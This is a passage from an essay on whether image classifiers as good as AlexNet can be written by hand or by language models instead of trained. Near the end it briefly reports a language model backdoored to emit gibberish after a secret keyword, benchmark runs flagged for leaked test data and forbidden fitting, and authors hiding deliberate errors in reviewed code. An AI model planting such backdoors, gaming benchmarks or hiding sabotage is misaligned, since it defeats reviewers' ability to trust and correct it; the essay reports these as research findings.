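Oyallon and colleagues did slightly better with scattering, reaching 79.6%. They applied three small trained layers separately to each of the 196 neighbourhoods and put fully connected layers on top. Only the fully connected layers combined information from different neighbourhoods, so the earlier layers worked with windows of 16 by 16 pixels. The researchers were surprised that the wider context seems to matter only at the very end.

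They also examined the first trained layer and found that it made the output less sensitive to local rotations. People understand rotation about as well as they understand shifts, so a programmer could write that part too. Oyallon and Mallat had already written a version of scattering that applies wavelets across angles as well as positions.

A classifier with fixed early layers can be more accurate than AlexNet. When Oyallon and colleagues put a shortened ResNet, a later and deeper kind of trained network, on top of fixed scattering, top-5 error fell to 11.4%. This is about the same as the standard 18-layer ResNet's error, though the hybrid had only ten trained layers. The hybrid also did better than fully trained networks when training pictures were scarce, presumably because it already tolerated shifts and did not need to learn this from examples.

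| System | Set by formula | Fitted to pictures | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | Wavelets, modulus, averaging | Linear classifier | 44.7% |
| Scattering, larger classifier | The same | AlexNet's type of classifier | 65.3% |
| Scattering, dictionary, linear classifier | The same | Condensing step, dictionary, linear classifier | 73.7% |
| Fisher vectors, linear classifier | SIFT | Clusters of patches, linear classifier | 74.3% |
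| Fisher vectors, trained layers | SIFT | Clusters of patches, four layers | 78.4% |
| Scattering, local trained layers | Wavelets, modulus, averaging | Three local layers and the classifier | 79.6% |
| Scattering, dictionary, larger classifier | The same | Condensing step, dictionary, AlexNet's type of classifier | 81.0% |
| Scattering, shortened ResNet | The same | Ten layers | 88.6% |

### Fixed filters throughout the network

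In all these systems, people fixed the first stages and left the later ones to training. In 2021 Florentin Guth, John Zarka and Stéphane Mallat instead built a network with fixed wavelets at every level, so people wrote every filter that compares neighbouring positions. Training sets only the numbers that mix the outputs of different filters at the same position. On ImageNet, such networks matched ResNets of similar depth.

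Guth and colleagues also disagreed with the explanation that two of them had given in 2019, when the dictionary network's benefit seemed to come from dropping weak matches. In the new networks, taking the modulus was enough, and a version that dropped weak responses instead did considerably worse. They called the modulus step phase collapse, because it discards the exact position of the stripes (the phase) and keeps their strength. If they are right, people already understood the important nonlinear operation but cannot supply the mixing between one modulus and the next.

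In 2025 Zahra Babaiee and colleagues reported similar evidence from a common type of network that also keeps spatial filtering separate from mixing. Its thousands of trained filters, they found, were mostly rescaled copies of eight. Networks with those eight filters frozen and the rest trained classified more than 80% of ImageNet pictures correctly. The eight were extracted from trained networks, but they closely match blurs, differences between blurs, and their slopes, which are the operations SIFT is built from. A programmer in the 1990s could have written all eight filters, but would have had no way to set the mixing weights.

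Some researchers have used random filters, which need neither understanding nor training. Kevin Jarrett and colleagues found in 2009 that a network with two stages of random filters recognised almost 63% of the objects in Caltech-101, a collection with 101 kinds of object. Their best trained version recognised a little over 65%. On a small collection, then, much of the accuracy comes from the architecture, because there is too little data for training to add much. Random filters do worse on ImageNet. In 2020 Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos left all the ordinary weights of deep ResNets random and trained only a scale and an offset for each filter's output. The best top-5 accuracy was 32%.

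Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues got a much better result from random weights, also in 2020. They never changed the value of a weight, but an algorithm used the labelled pictures to decide which connections to keep. The surviving part of a large random network performed as well as a normally trained ResNet with 34 layers. This was still learning, because all the network's information about cats and dogs is in the tens of millions of yes-or-no decisions the algorithm made.

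### Small patches are enough

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge used BagNets to test how complicated the mixing is. BagNets are trained networks that process a picture only in small patches. A BagNet computes a score for every category in each patch, averages the scores over all patches, and chooses the category with the highest average. As in the bag of visual words, the arrangement of the patches makes no difference. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the top-5 accuracy was 87.6%, and patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet.

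This removes some of the difficulties of writing a rule for cats by hand, such as having to find a head before looking for ears, or working out which parts a cushion hides. A classifier as good as AlexNet needs one function that takes the 867 numbers in a small colour patch and returns 1,000 scores. The only step after that is to average the scores across patches.

But that function, though simple in form, is probably harder for a person to write than a rule about ears. Most 17-pixel-wide patches of a cat photograph show only a bit of fur, a bit of sofa or a blurred edge. People have little idea how much a particular patch of brown fur should count for "tabby cat" and against "red fox". Brendel and Bethge trained every weight in their networks.

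### Rewriting a trained part

The other approach starts with a network that already works. From about 2018, a group at OpenAI studied InceptionV1, a Google network that won the 2014 contest with a top-5 error of 6.7%. They tried to find out what each unit detects and how its weights make it detect that. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) use the word "circuit" for a group of connected units that compute something together.

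The best-studied example from Olah and colleagues is a family of ten units that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. They collected pictures to which these units respond strongly and drew artificial curves to test them. When they gradually rotated pictures, one unit's response faded as the next one's grew. They also examined the 5 by 5 grid of weights through which an early curve detector feeds into a later one, and found that the large positive weights lie along a curve of the same shape.

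A short piece of a curve is almost a straight line, and the direction of that line changes steadily along the curve. On a curve of radius 60 pixels, the direction 30 pixels along from the top has turned by 30/60 = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. So a curve detector should give a positive weight to level lines at the top and to lines tilted by 29 degrees at the point 30 pixels along. In the network, simple stripe filters feed into rough line detectors, which feed into better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed into the final curve detectors. To detect a curve at another angle, the network uses nearly the same weights, rotated.

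Once researchers understood how InceptionV1's curve detectors worked, they wrote their own version. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of units over five layers, ending in curve detectors, without copying the values from InceptionV1. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two sets of detectors on artificial curves with a range of radii and angles, and the hand-written units responded in approximately the same way. They worked less well than the trained ones on the colours and textures of real photographs.

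The curve circuit counts as explicit design even by the strictest standard, because someone set roughly 50,000 weights by hand and could give a reason for each group of them. But it contains less than 1% of InceptionV1's roughly 7 million weights, and its hundreds of units are at most a tenth of the network's 10,000 or so. There were also far fewer than 50,000 separate things to understand, because the layers share a few patterns in many rotated copies.

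Curves are also a favourable case because they are an early feature with an exact geometrical description, and a programmer could have thought of them without studying any network. Olah and colleagues describe a less expected feature. Some units respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to find the edge of an object against a blurred background. This is easy to write down once someone has pointed it out, so a trained network can give ideas to people who write features by hand.

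The later layers are less completely understood. Olah estimated in 2020 that his group understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The early layers have 1,056 units, so by his estimate the group understood only about a quarter of the rest that well. He thought nobody yet understood any non-trivial network completely.

Knowing what a unit detects is also not enough to write it by hand. When Olah's group removed a unit that detects animal heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right, which is good evidence of what the unit does. But to replace the unit, a person would have to set its weights from dozens of earlier units for eyes, snouts and fur, and write those units too. Even in the curve circuit, the researchers did not know the purpose of many small weights. Leaving out small weights can matter,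 because a thousand weights of 0.01 can together outweigh a single weight of 1.

### Units with several meanings

The main obstacle to rewriting the whole network is that many units have no single meaning. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these had something in common, such as their shape, and concluded that the unit detects each of them separately. They call such units polysemantic.

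A programmer cannot give a reason for a weight between two units that each have several meanings. If each unit has five meanings, the weight stands for 25 connections, and its value is a compromise between them. That value may be right for detecting cats' faces but unavoidably interfere with detecting cars.

Olah and colleagues suspect that networks mix features in this way to fit more of them into a limited number of units, which they call superposition. Suppose a network has to record three features using only two numbers, which can be negative. It represents feature A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). To check for A, a later unit multiplies the two numbers by A's own pair, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If A is present, the result is 1. If B or C is present, the sum is −0.5 and the result is 0. The checks for B and C work in the same way. So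 two numbers can hold three features, provided that only one is present at a time. If A and B appear together, the checks for A and B each give 0.5 instead of 1.

Using one unit to detect both cat faces and the fronts of cars works well for photographs, since few contain both. But someone who wants to rewrite the network by hand has to either copy the mixed unit, without a reason for each number, or give every feature its own unit. Separate units would make the network readable but much larger, and nobody knows how many features there are.

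### Separating the features

The most popular tool for separating mixed features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the outputs of one layer of a larger network. It learns a dictionary with more entries than the layer has units, and describes each output as a sum of a few entries. The mathematics is almost the same as for the dictionary of Zarka and colleagues, but they used theirs to improve a classifier. Researchers train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce what the classifier already computes, and hope that each entry will have one meaning.

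*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applies sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same network the OpenAI group had studied. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors, at angles the ten known units had covered poorly, and split some polysemantic units into simpler features. To avoid being misled by the most striking examples, the researchers sampled pictures from ten levels of response, from weak to strong. The result qualifies the earlier achievement, because the hand-written curve detectors imitated the known units, while part of the network's curve detection was spread over other units and had not been found.

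Later work has made it less certain that these dictionaries reveal the network's own parts. In 2025 Thomas Fel and colleagues reported that identical sparse autoencoders, trained on similar data, can produce sharply different dictionaries for the same vision model. They got more stable results by requiring each entry to be a blend of outputs that the model produces. Anyone writing a program from such a dictionary needs at least this stability, because if two runs give different lists of features, at least one list partly reflects the sparse autoencoder rather than the classifier.

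Another option is to train a network that is easier to read from the start. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 with small language models, networks that predict the next piece of a text. They forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. In one task, the model had to close quoted text in a computer program with the matching quotation mark, single or double. The researchers could trace the whole calculation, and a programmer could write the same circuit in an afternoon. A few units detect the opening quotation mark and record which kind it is, and a later step locates that mark and copies its kind to the end.

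Making the weights sparser also made the models less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had not gotten beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. That limit would not obviously rule out a readable image classifier, since AlexNet has 61 million weights and SqueezeNet about 1.2 million. But recognising a tabby cat has no exact rule like the one people already knew for matching quotation marks. A sparse circuit for "cat" might be short and sensible, or it might be thousands of small patches of evidence with weights that no one can justify. BagNets make the second outcome seem more likely to me.

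For very small networks, researchers have automated the whole conversion from trained network to code. One method trains a network on a simple algorithmic task, simplifies the network, and turns it into Python, either by listing its possible internal states or by finding formulas that fit its numbers. This works where a short exact program exists and the network has learned it.

If someone rewrote a complete classifier and could give a reason for every number, the result would satisfy the definition of explicit design, and other people could examine it as Mackworth examined Roberts's program. But people would have learned what to write from a trained network. That matters little to someone deciding whether to trust the program, but it means the rewrite would not show whether people could have written such a classifier without training one first.

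### Where the fitting begins

The hand-made parts in these experiments (wavelets, SIFT, the eight filters and the curve detectors) all come from facts about light, lenses and shapes that hold for every photograph. For example, moving the camera shifts the picture, and turning an object rotates its edges. A programmer can use such facts to work out what a classifier should ignore, without knowing what the categories are.

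The fitted parts depend on the categories. ImageNet has separate labels for tabby cats and tiger cats, as well as for Persian, Siamese and Egyptian cats. The line between a tabby and a tiger cat depends on how people use the words and, in practice, on which pictures the ImageNet workers accepted under each label. A programmer can't derive it from facts about lenses. In every system described here that came near AlexNet's accuracy, an algorithm learned where to draw such lines from labelled examples.

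Researchers had so many labels that they had no reason to write the last stage by hand, so the lack of a reported example is weak evidence that it is impossible. Zarka and colleagues' comparison is stronger evidence that it would be difficult. They kept the scattering transform and the type of classifier the same, and removing the learned dictionary lowered accuracy by almost 16 points. Anyone writing the classifier by hand would have to replace both that dictionary and the millions of fitted weights above it.

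## Can AI systems write the classifier instead of people?

The claim that nobody has written a classifier as good as AlexNet is about human programmers. Language models write code far faster than people, and since 2024 several groups have asked them to write all or part of an image classifier. On photographs, these classifiers have performed nearly as well as ordinary trained ones only when they included a component trained on pictures.

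### The argument from programming effort

In 2024 Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie proposed building AI systems by having language models write ordinary code, an approach they call constructability. A language model would write a first version and improve it through small changes. People and automatic tests would check each change before it was added, much as they do at software companies now. The finished system would be readable, so nobody would have to work out afterwards what it had learned, as they would with a trained system.

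They argue, in part, that programmers may not have put in enough work. They estimated that IBM's Watson, which won a television quiz in 2011, took about 100 person-years, and that Google's code took about 1.8 million person-years. They also calculated that a person who learned one concept a minute for twenty years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code each, that makes 100 million lines, roughly the length of macOS. The estimate is generous, because twenty years contain only 10.5 million minutes, which would leave the person no time to sleep.

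Their best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that used no neural network before 2020. Its rating rose by more than 700 Elo points while its code stayed about the same length. With a lead that large, the newer version should score about 98% in a long match against the older one. But chess programmers know exactly what is on every square, and they can test a change by having the program play a few thousand games.

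The estimate of effort mainly addresses the objection that the program would be too long, and SqueezeNet's small size had already weakened that objection. Ten lines of code per concept would be plenty, but nobody knows which ten lines would detect a concept such as fur.

Gédéon and Segerie tried the idea on one ImageNet flower category. They divided the flower into parts, such as petals and a central disk, and used a trained network to cut photographs into segments. They trained one small network to recognise petals and another to recognise disks, and built a detector for whole flower heads that used both. Half the pictures showed the flower, and the full system classified 76% of all the pictures correctly, though a later comment gives 79%. A small network trained on the whole task in the ordinary way reached 92%.

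Every component of this system that worked on pixels was a trained network. People designed the layout, as they did for AlexNet. Classifying images through named parts lowered accuracy by at least 13 points. The pair also had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, build a list of parts for many kinds of object from training pictures. The list grew in proportion to the number of pictures, so it was turning into a record of the examples, though the pair hoped that Claude could tidy it from time to time.

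### Features written by a language model

Poesia and Sampaio (2025), in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, returned to the older combination of written features and a fitted classifier, but had a language model write the features. Their classifier is a decision tree, which asks one question at a time about the value of a feature and moves left or right depending on the answer. At the end of each path is a leaf, which gives the category. Their better method grows the tree and the list of features together:

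1. Find the leaf that causes the most errors on the training pictures.
2. Describe to the language model the questions that lead to this leaf and the categories that end up there, and ask for new features as Python functions.
3. Calculate the new features for the pictures in the leaf, and pick the feature and threshold that separate the categories best.

Entropy is one measure of how mixed a leaf is. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each category's share of the leaf. A leaf with 50 fives and 50 eights has an entropy of 1 bit. If a new question sends 45 fives and 5 eights to the left and the rest to the right, each side has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

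For one leaf that held mostly fives and eights, GPT-5 mini wrote 30 lines of code that count the loose ends of pen strokes. A 5 has some loose ends, while an 8 has few because it consists of closed loops. This single feature counts as explicit design because anyone can follow the reason for it. The model wrote it without seeing any pictures, using only category names such as "digit 5".

After up to 1,000 rounds, Poesia and Sampaio trained a random forest (500 decision trees that vote) on all the features. They tested it on handwritten digits and on small greyscale pictures of clothes.

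| Classifier | Digits | Clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Forest on raw pixels, no written features | 95.6% | 88.3% |
| Forest on written features, best version | 96.9% | 88.5% |
| Trained convolutional networks | 98.7% and 98.8% | 89.5% and 90.9% |

The written features compare well with the trained networks, but a forest given only the raw pixels (first row) does almost as well as one given the features. On clothes the difference is 22 pictures out of 10,000, which chance could easily produce. Features from the researchers' other method do worse than raw pixels on both tasks. The tasks are too easy to show what written features add, and Poesia and Sampaio call them sanity checks. They also note that each function works directly from the pixels and cannot use another function's output, so the functions cannot combine edges into larger parts such as ears, as the layers of a deep network do. This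 limitation would matter more on photographs.

A study from Carnegie Mellon University dropped the forest and aimed for programs short enough to read. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had a language model write one rule at a time for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person has a high income. In each round the model receives up to 100 labelled examples and returns a Python function that either applies to an example or doesn't. An ordinary program then fits the rule's weight on the whole training set. If p is the total weight of the "yes" examples to which the rule applies, and q that of the "no" examples, the rule's weight is, leaving out a small correction,

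α = ½ ln(p / q)

With p = 0.30 and q = 0.10, α is 0.55. The program then multiplies the weight of those "yes" examples by e^−α and that of the "no" examples by e^α, which brings both totals to 0.17. The examples that the rule got wrong therefore appear more often in the next sample, and the language model writes its next rule mainly for them. To classify a new case, the program adds the weights of the rules that apply, plus a constant.

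On seven tables of data with 1,200 training examples each, the language model's rules had an average error of 22.5%. An older algorithm that searches for rules mechanically had 23.4% with samples of the same size. The language model's advantage was much larger on spam messages and product reviews. Kumar and colleagues did not test images, but they did replace the names of columns and values with arbitrary codes, and the error increased significantly. With the real names, the model could use what it had learned about incomes and jobs to write better rules. The columns in a photograph are brightness values without names, which suggests that the model would not have this advantage on images.

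### Playing games without a neural network

In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) let a coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, work for much longer on each problem. A coding agent is a language model that can also run programs and read their output. Weng asked Codex to write programs for video games and simulated robots, and did not allow it to train a neural network.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Codex soon had a program that predicted where the ball would land and scored 387. The program rarely missed, but the ball got stuck in a loop where it hit no more bricks. After looking at the video, Codex added a rule to aim slightly off-centre if the score had not changed for a while, and the program reached 507. Another rule, to aim three steps ahead of fast, low balls, raised the score to 839. Codex then reduced the off-centre aim as the ball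 came close to the paddle, and the program reached 864, the highest score the game allows.

Weng's other results are also strong. The controller for a simulated four-legged robot started as a gait made of sine waves, gained feedback for balance and direction, and ended with a routine that tests short movements in a physics simulator before the robot makes them. It scored over 6,000, about as much as trained networks commonly do. In the first-person shooter Doom, a program that used only standard image-processing functions averaged 557 points over ten runs.

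Two of these programs took pictures as input. The final Breakout program finds the ball and paddle by colour, which works because the game always draws them in the same colours. Doom is harder, but it also builds its scenes from a limited set of drawings. In this respect, images from both games are more like a barcode or a lit factory bench than a photograph of a cat.

Weng thinks that written rules failed because maintaining them was too much work for people, and that coding agents can do that work. Better maintenance would reduce interference between rules, but an agent would still have to work out which rules to write. Weng is as optimistic about written programs as anyone cited here, yet he says he "cannot imagine" an agent solving ImageNet in pure Python without a neural network. For robots, he suggests small trained networks for perception, with written rules around them. This is a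 judgement rather than an experimental result, and he made it after working with a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

### Writing the weights directly

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that a language model can also write the weights of a neural network, a method they called weight-space programming. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a network that plays a miniature Breakout on a 10-by-10 grid. Astra had the game's source code but could not run anything, and it wrote all 20,486 weights in a single reply. The network scored 517, compared with 25 for a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps.

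A person can do this too if the inputs are zeros and ones and the rule is known. For example, a unit of the kind AlexNet uses could have two inputs. The first is 1 if the ball is in column 3, and the second is 1 if the ball is moving right. With weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the unit computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Enough of these units can express any rule about the grid.

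Goworek, Hickey and colleagues repeated the experiment at the Alan Turing Institute in London within days (*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, 2026). Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307 in three attempts. To rule out memorisation, they asked Astra for networks to play two versions of the game that exist nowhere else, one mirrored and one upside down. The new networks averaged 515 on both, while a network for the standard game scored almost nothing on them. Claude Opus 5.5 could also write such networks, though it often used up its text allowance before it reached the weights.

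The comparison with training is less impressive than it looks. Goworek and colleagues note that other researchers have trained networks that score about 679 on this game, although those researchers may count the score differently. The best-known of the other MIT results is also less impressive than it looks. *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, an article on the Czech technology site Root.cz, reports that Astra changed 0.016% of the weights in a small language model, and the model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The model had been repeating itself instead of finishing its answers, and Astra fixed that fault without teaching it any mathematics. One critic, Curtis Pyke, found that the gain shrinks sharply under other settings for generating text.

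### A program first, then the weights

Another critic, Andreas Maier, argued that the model designs an ordinary program and then translates it into weights. If so, a language model can do no more by writing weights than by writing Python, and describing a cat is just as hard either way. Good evidence suggests he is right about the games.

Only 815 of the 20,486 weights in Astra's Breakout network are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. Goworek and colleagues gave the weights to two language models and asked for equivalent Python code, without letting them run the network. Both models found that two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

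The order in which the abilities appeared supports the same conclusion. In July 2026 the strongest Claude model could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, but its networks scored about 31. Astra's networks came later and still score only half to two-thirds as much as its programs.

Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, made the most careful comparison, using 20 unpublished puzzle games. The models received the code for the rules and had to produce a player for levels they had not been shown. When they had to fill in the 57,289 weights of a given network, the best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts. Python programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97% to 100%. The networks fell further behind on harder games.

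Lehmann also let the models design their own networks, and these solved between 68% and 90%. On average, 93% of their weights were exactly zero, and most of the others were small whole numbers or powers of two. He calls these networks programs in network form. When he kept the best model's designs but trained the weights from scratch, the networks solved 1%, so the originals are not the kind of network that training produces. However, his rules prohibited any fitting or search, which pushes a model towards weights it can work out by reasoning.

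### Digits and photographs

If the writer needs a program to start from, it should do badly on tasks for which nobody has one. Goworek and colleagues tested this with handwritten digits. Astra had to write a network with two layers of 32 units, again in one reply and without any pictures. It set up detectors for ink in certain regions, for strokes and for the insides of loops, and matched the results against several typical forms of each digit. The three networks it wrote classified 56%, 47% and 46% of the digits correctly. They recognised most zeros and ones but only about a fifth of the nines.

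Guessing would give 10%, so Astra turned some knowledge of what digits look like into weights. But a very simple fitted program gets 82% right by averaging the training pictures of each digit and picking the digit whose average is closest to the new picture. Training the same network, instead of having Astra fill in the weights, gives 97%. Having Astra write a digit classifier in Python under the same conditions would show whether it lacked good rules or only failed to encode them as weights.

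*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (Ok and Lee, 2026) provides the most direct answer so far for photographs. The study used CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures 32 pixels wide, in ten categories such as cats, ships and lorries. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the weights for eight classifier designs, five of which were meant to be easy to write, with named filters for colours and edges. Accuracy was between 21% and 28%, compared with 10% for guessing. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, reached almost 30% with one of the designs.

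That is about what training achieves with 100 labelled pictures, or ten per category. Training the same eight designs on 45,000 labelled pictures gave accuracies between 49% and 71%. A 2012 network by AlexNet's makers got 89% of these pictures right. Showing Claude 192 labelled pictures from each category made little difference, although Ok and Lee did not allow it to analyse them with code.

A second experiment on the same pictures reached 96.1% accuracy. A network called DINOv2, already trained on a huge number of photographs, first converted every patch of a picture into one of 256 codes. Claude only had to write a table of how much each code counts towards each category. It did this by looking at up to 1,280 pictures, five for each code, and naming the object in each. The system therefore relied on two trained components, DINOv2 for the features and Claude's own vision for the labels.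 Fitting the table to 100 labelled pictures instead gave 95.8%, and Ok and Lee conclude that the accuracy comes from DINOv2.

| What the language model wrote | Task | What came from training | Accuracy | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 features in Python | Digits | Forest of decision trees | 96.9% | 98.7% to 98.8% |
| All weights | Digits | Nothing | 46% to 56% | 96.7% |
| All weights | CIFAR-10 | Nothing | 21% to 30% | 49% to 71% |
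| Table of scores | CIFAR-10 | DINOv2 and its 256 codes | 96.1% | 98.0% with the same codes |

"Nothing" in the table refers to training on the task itself, since training had of course shaped the language model.

The writer doesn't always need a complete program in advance. Ok and Lee also had Claude write networks that sort news articles into four topics, given only the topic names and a list of 2,000 common words. These networks were right about 84% of the time. Networks trained from scratch needed thousands of labelled articles to do as well. Nobody has an exact rule for what makes an article a sports report either, but anyone can say that the word "coach" is evidence of one. A single weight among the 363 in an image filter has no such meaning, and Ok and Lee think this is why the method fails on pixels.

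So no written network is known to classify natural photographs well. It is unclear how far a more determined attempt would get, since Astra had only one reply in which to write its digit classifier, and Claude was not allowed to compute anything from the CIFAR-10 pictures. Nobody seems to have given a current coding agent several weeks, the ImageNet training pictures and instructions to write a classifier in plain code, as Weng did on a smaller scale for Breakout. The results on digits suggest that such an agent would make real progress once it started to calculate averages from the pictures, which is already a way of fitting the classifier to data.

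### Would success refute the claim?

If a language model wrote a readable program that matched AlexNet, it would still be true that people had not written one. But that would no longer support the conclusion that capable systems must be learned, because another machine could write the program instead.

One reply is that such a program is still learned, but indirectly. The language model learned about cats in training, and the numbers in the code it writes could come from that knowledge, much as a typist could copy out AlexNet's weights. *Program-as-Weights* (2026) describes a system in which this dependence on training is easy to see. A person describes a task in plain language, such as picking out the important lines in a computer's log, and a network with 4 billion weights turns the description into a small neural component that does the task. The description may be a sentence or two long,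 so the component's standard for which lines are important must come largely from the network that processes the description.

If an AI system writes the classifier, the system's own training matters to anyone asking whether vision is possible without learning, as with a hand-written copy of a trained network. It matters much less to someone who wants to read a system before running it. A correct proof is just as good when a trained network produces it, and the same would be true of a classifier whose code included a good reason for every number.

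Another reply is that an agent which revises its code after each test is searching, as gradient descent does. Codex, for example, settled on aiming three steps ahead in Breakout because the score went up. How much of a program comes from such a search depends on the feedback the agent gets. If it tests 1,000 versions of a classifier on 50,000 pictures and learns only how many each version got right, each result carries at most 15.6 bits, or about 2 kilobytes in total. The compressed SqueezeNet is over 200 times as large. So an agent that matched AlexNet with no other feedback would have taken most of its program from its own knowledge. This limit doesn't apply if the agent can also open the labelled pictures and compute statistics from them.

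Researchers who study written weights have had to guard against hidden fitting. Lehmann reports that an early experiment by a researcher named Singh turned up leaked test data, forbidden fitting and tables of memorised answers. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) therefore keeps the models in a sealed environment and counts every time they run a network, because a model with unlimited tries could find a working edit by trial and error. Even so, the benchmark's software flagged 11 of 77 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 for possible violations, and nobody had yet reviewed these flags. The two strongest models scored 0.83 and 0.86 out of 1 at writing small networks from scratch, but no model's repair of a language model came close to a trained fix.

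### Could people check the code?

The main attraction of constructability is that a person can read through the program, and this works for small programs. Kumar and colleagues' classifiers typically have between 5 and 14 rules. Kumar and colleagues also mention a case in which investigators of a hacking incident needed to sort messages from AI agents. Other AI agents tended to be too charitable when judging the messages directly, so the investigators instead used the agents to help write simple text patterns that people could inspect.

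Ok and Lee also measured whether correcting one fact leaves a system's other answers unchanged. They had language models write systems that answer multiple-choice science questions from a table of facts, one fact per line. Deleting a line usually changed about one answer out of 3,530. When Claude instead put its facts into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, deleting a line changed about 5 answers in one version and 1,351 in another. The tables are easy to correct but not very accurate, and the best got 54% of the questions right, against 82% for a small trained language model.

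Readable code already helps to explain mistakes in classifying photographs. Poesia and Sampaio fitted a forest of written features to pictures of land birds and water birds. It recognised every land bird in front of land but only 84% of those in front of water. For one bird it got wrong, two of the three features that mattered most measured how green the middle of the picture was, and the comments in the code described both as tests for vegetation. Anyone reading the code could therefore see that the classifier was using the background to classify the bird.

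Another feature, commented "bird color cue", calculates the share of reddish pixels in the middle of the picture. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the code does this correctly, but reading it won't show whether those pixels indicate the colour of a bird. The reviewer would have to look at example photographs to find out, as someone testing a trained network does. The reviewer would also have a lot to read. Each prediction by the forest can involve 25,000 comparisons, since it has 500 trees that are up to 50 questions deep, and one of the chess programs from the same study has 50,000 lines.

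Language models could do some of the reviewing. They are good at reading networks that other language models wrote, but much worse at reading trained networks. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had trained to produce gibberish after a secret keyword. Astra identified the sabotaged model in all ten attempts when the sabotage had continued throughout training, and in seven of ten when it came at the end, but it never found the keyword.

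A reviewer must also consider that the author may be hiding something. Programmers in the Underhanded C Contest competed to write harmful code that looked innocent, and they were good at it. Strict style rules make such code harder to write. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for instance, requires almost every loop to have a limit that a checking program can confirm. But a classifier contains thousands of numbers that set how much each piece of evidence counts against the others. If reddish pixels count for 0.3 when 0.2 would be right, a reviewer can't tell from the code whether the error was deliberate.

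## Does what holds for image recognition hold for intelligent systems in general?

A robot that delivers parcels has to recognise a child on the pavement, but it also has to plan a route, control its motors and work out who gives way. Even if it has to learn recognition, programmers might be able to write the rest by hand. Chess, speech recognition and driving are useful tests because researchers have built both hand-written and learned programs for each and measured how well they performed.

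### The case for learning everything

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods able to use ever more computation eventually beat methods that build in what people know about a task. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In computer vision, neural networks replaced SIFT and the older models built from edges and cylinders.

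His explanation is mainly economic. Researchers plan projects as if computing power will stay constant, so adding their own knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program, and at first it helps. But if the price of computation halves every two years, the same budget buys about a thousand times as much after twenty years. A program made of special cases, such as VISIONS, usually can't use the extra power.

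Sutton's lesson covers search as well as learning. Search means trying out many possibilities, such as chess moves and the replies to them, and people write search procedures by hand because they understand why these procedures work. So Sutton is arguing against writing knowledge of the subject into a program, and many programs can still be written by hand without it. He says that learning played no big role in the winning program in his chess example.

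Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, describes a repeating pattern. Researchers first try to program a system themselves, then write some components and let an algorithm learn how to use them, and finally let it learn the whole system. He cites vision, speech, touch and translation as examples, and expects the pattern to extend to the design of the networks themselves. He notes that an automatic search had produced the architecture with the best ImageNet score at the time, but most of the leading image classifiers since about 2021 have used architectures that people designed.

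Clune also argues that learning as much as possible is the only approach known to work, since evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind. Evolution's success is good evidence that search can produce intelligence, but it is no evidence that design can't, because evolution cannot reason about a design and could only have worked by search.

Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, meaning that it produces nothing useful at first and becomes useful only through experience. The rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate reactions and drives. Neuroscientists disagree about how much structure the cortex has at birth, so the percentage is a hypothesis. Still, Byrnes expects people to write the learning algorithm of a brain-like machine, as they do now, and automatic search to set perhaps a few hundred bits of it.

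### Chess

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves. The simplest way to score a position is to count the pieces. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used about 8,000 features of a position, and its makers set most of those features' weights by hand. It examined over 100 million positions a second. Sutton credits this search for the win, and Deep Blue could hardly have won without it, but the features were human knowledge of chess.

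Stockfish also relied only on a hand-written evaluation until August 2020, although its developers tuned many of the numbers in it by having the program play itself. They then added a neural network with about 10 million weights. In their own fast test games, the new version gained roughly 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against the old one. They deleted the hand-written evaluation in 2023.

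The old version of Stockfish, with its handwritten evaluation, was already far stronger than any human player, so a capable program doesn't have to be learned, though chess does support the weaker claim that the best program will be. The network also depended partly on the code it replaced, because the developers had trained it on positions that Stockfish had scored with its handwritten evaluation and a moderately deep search.

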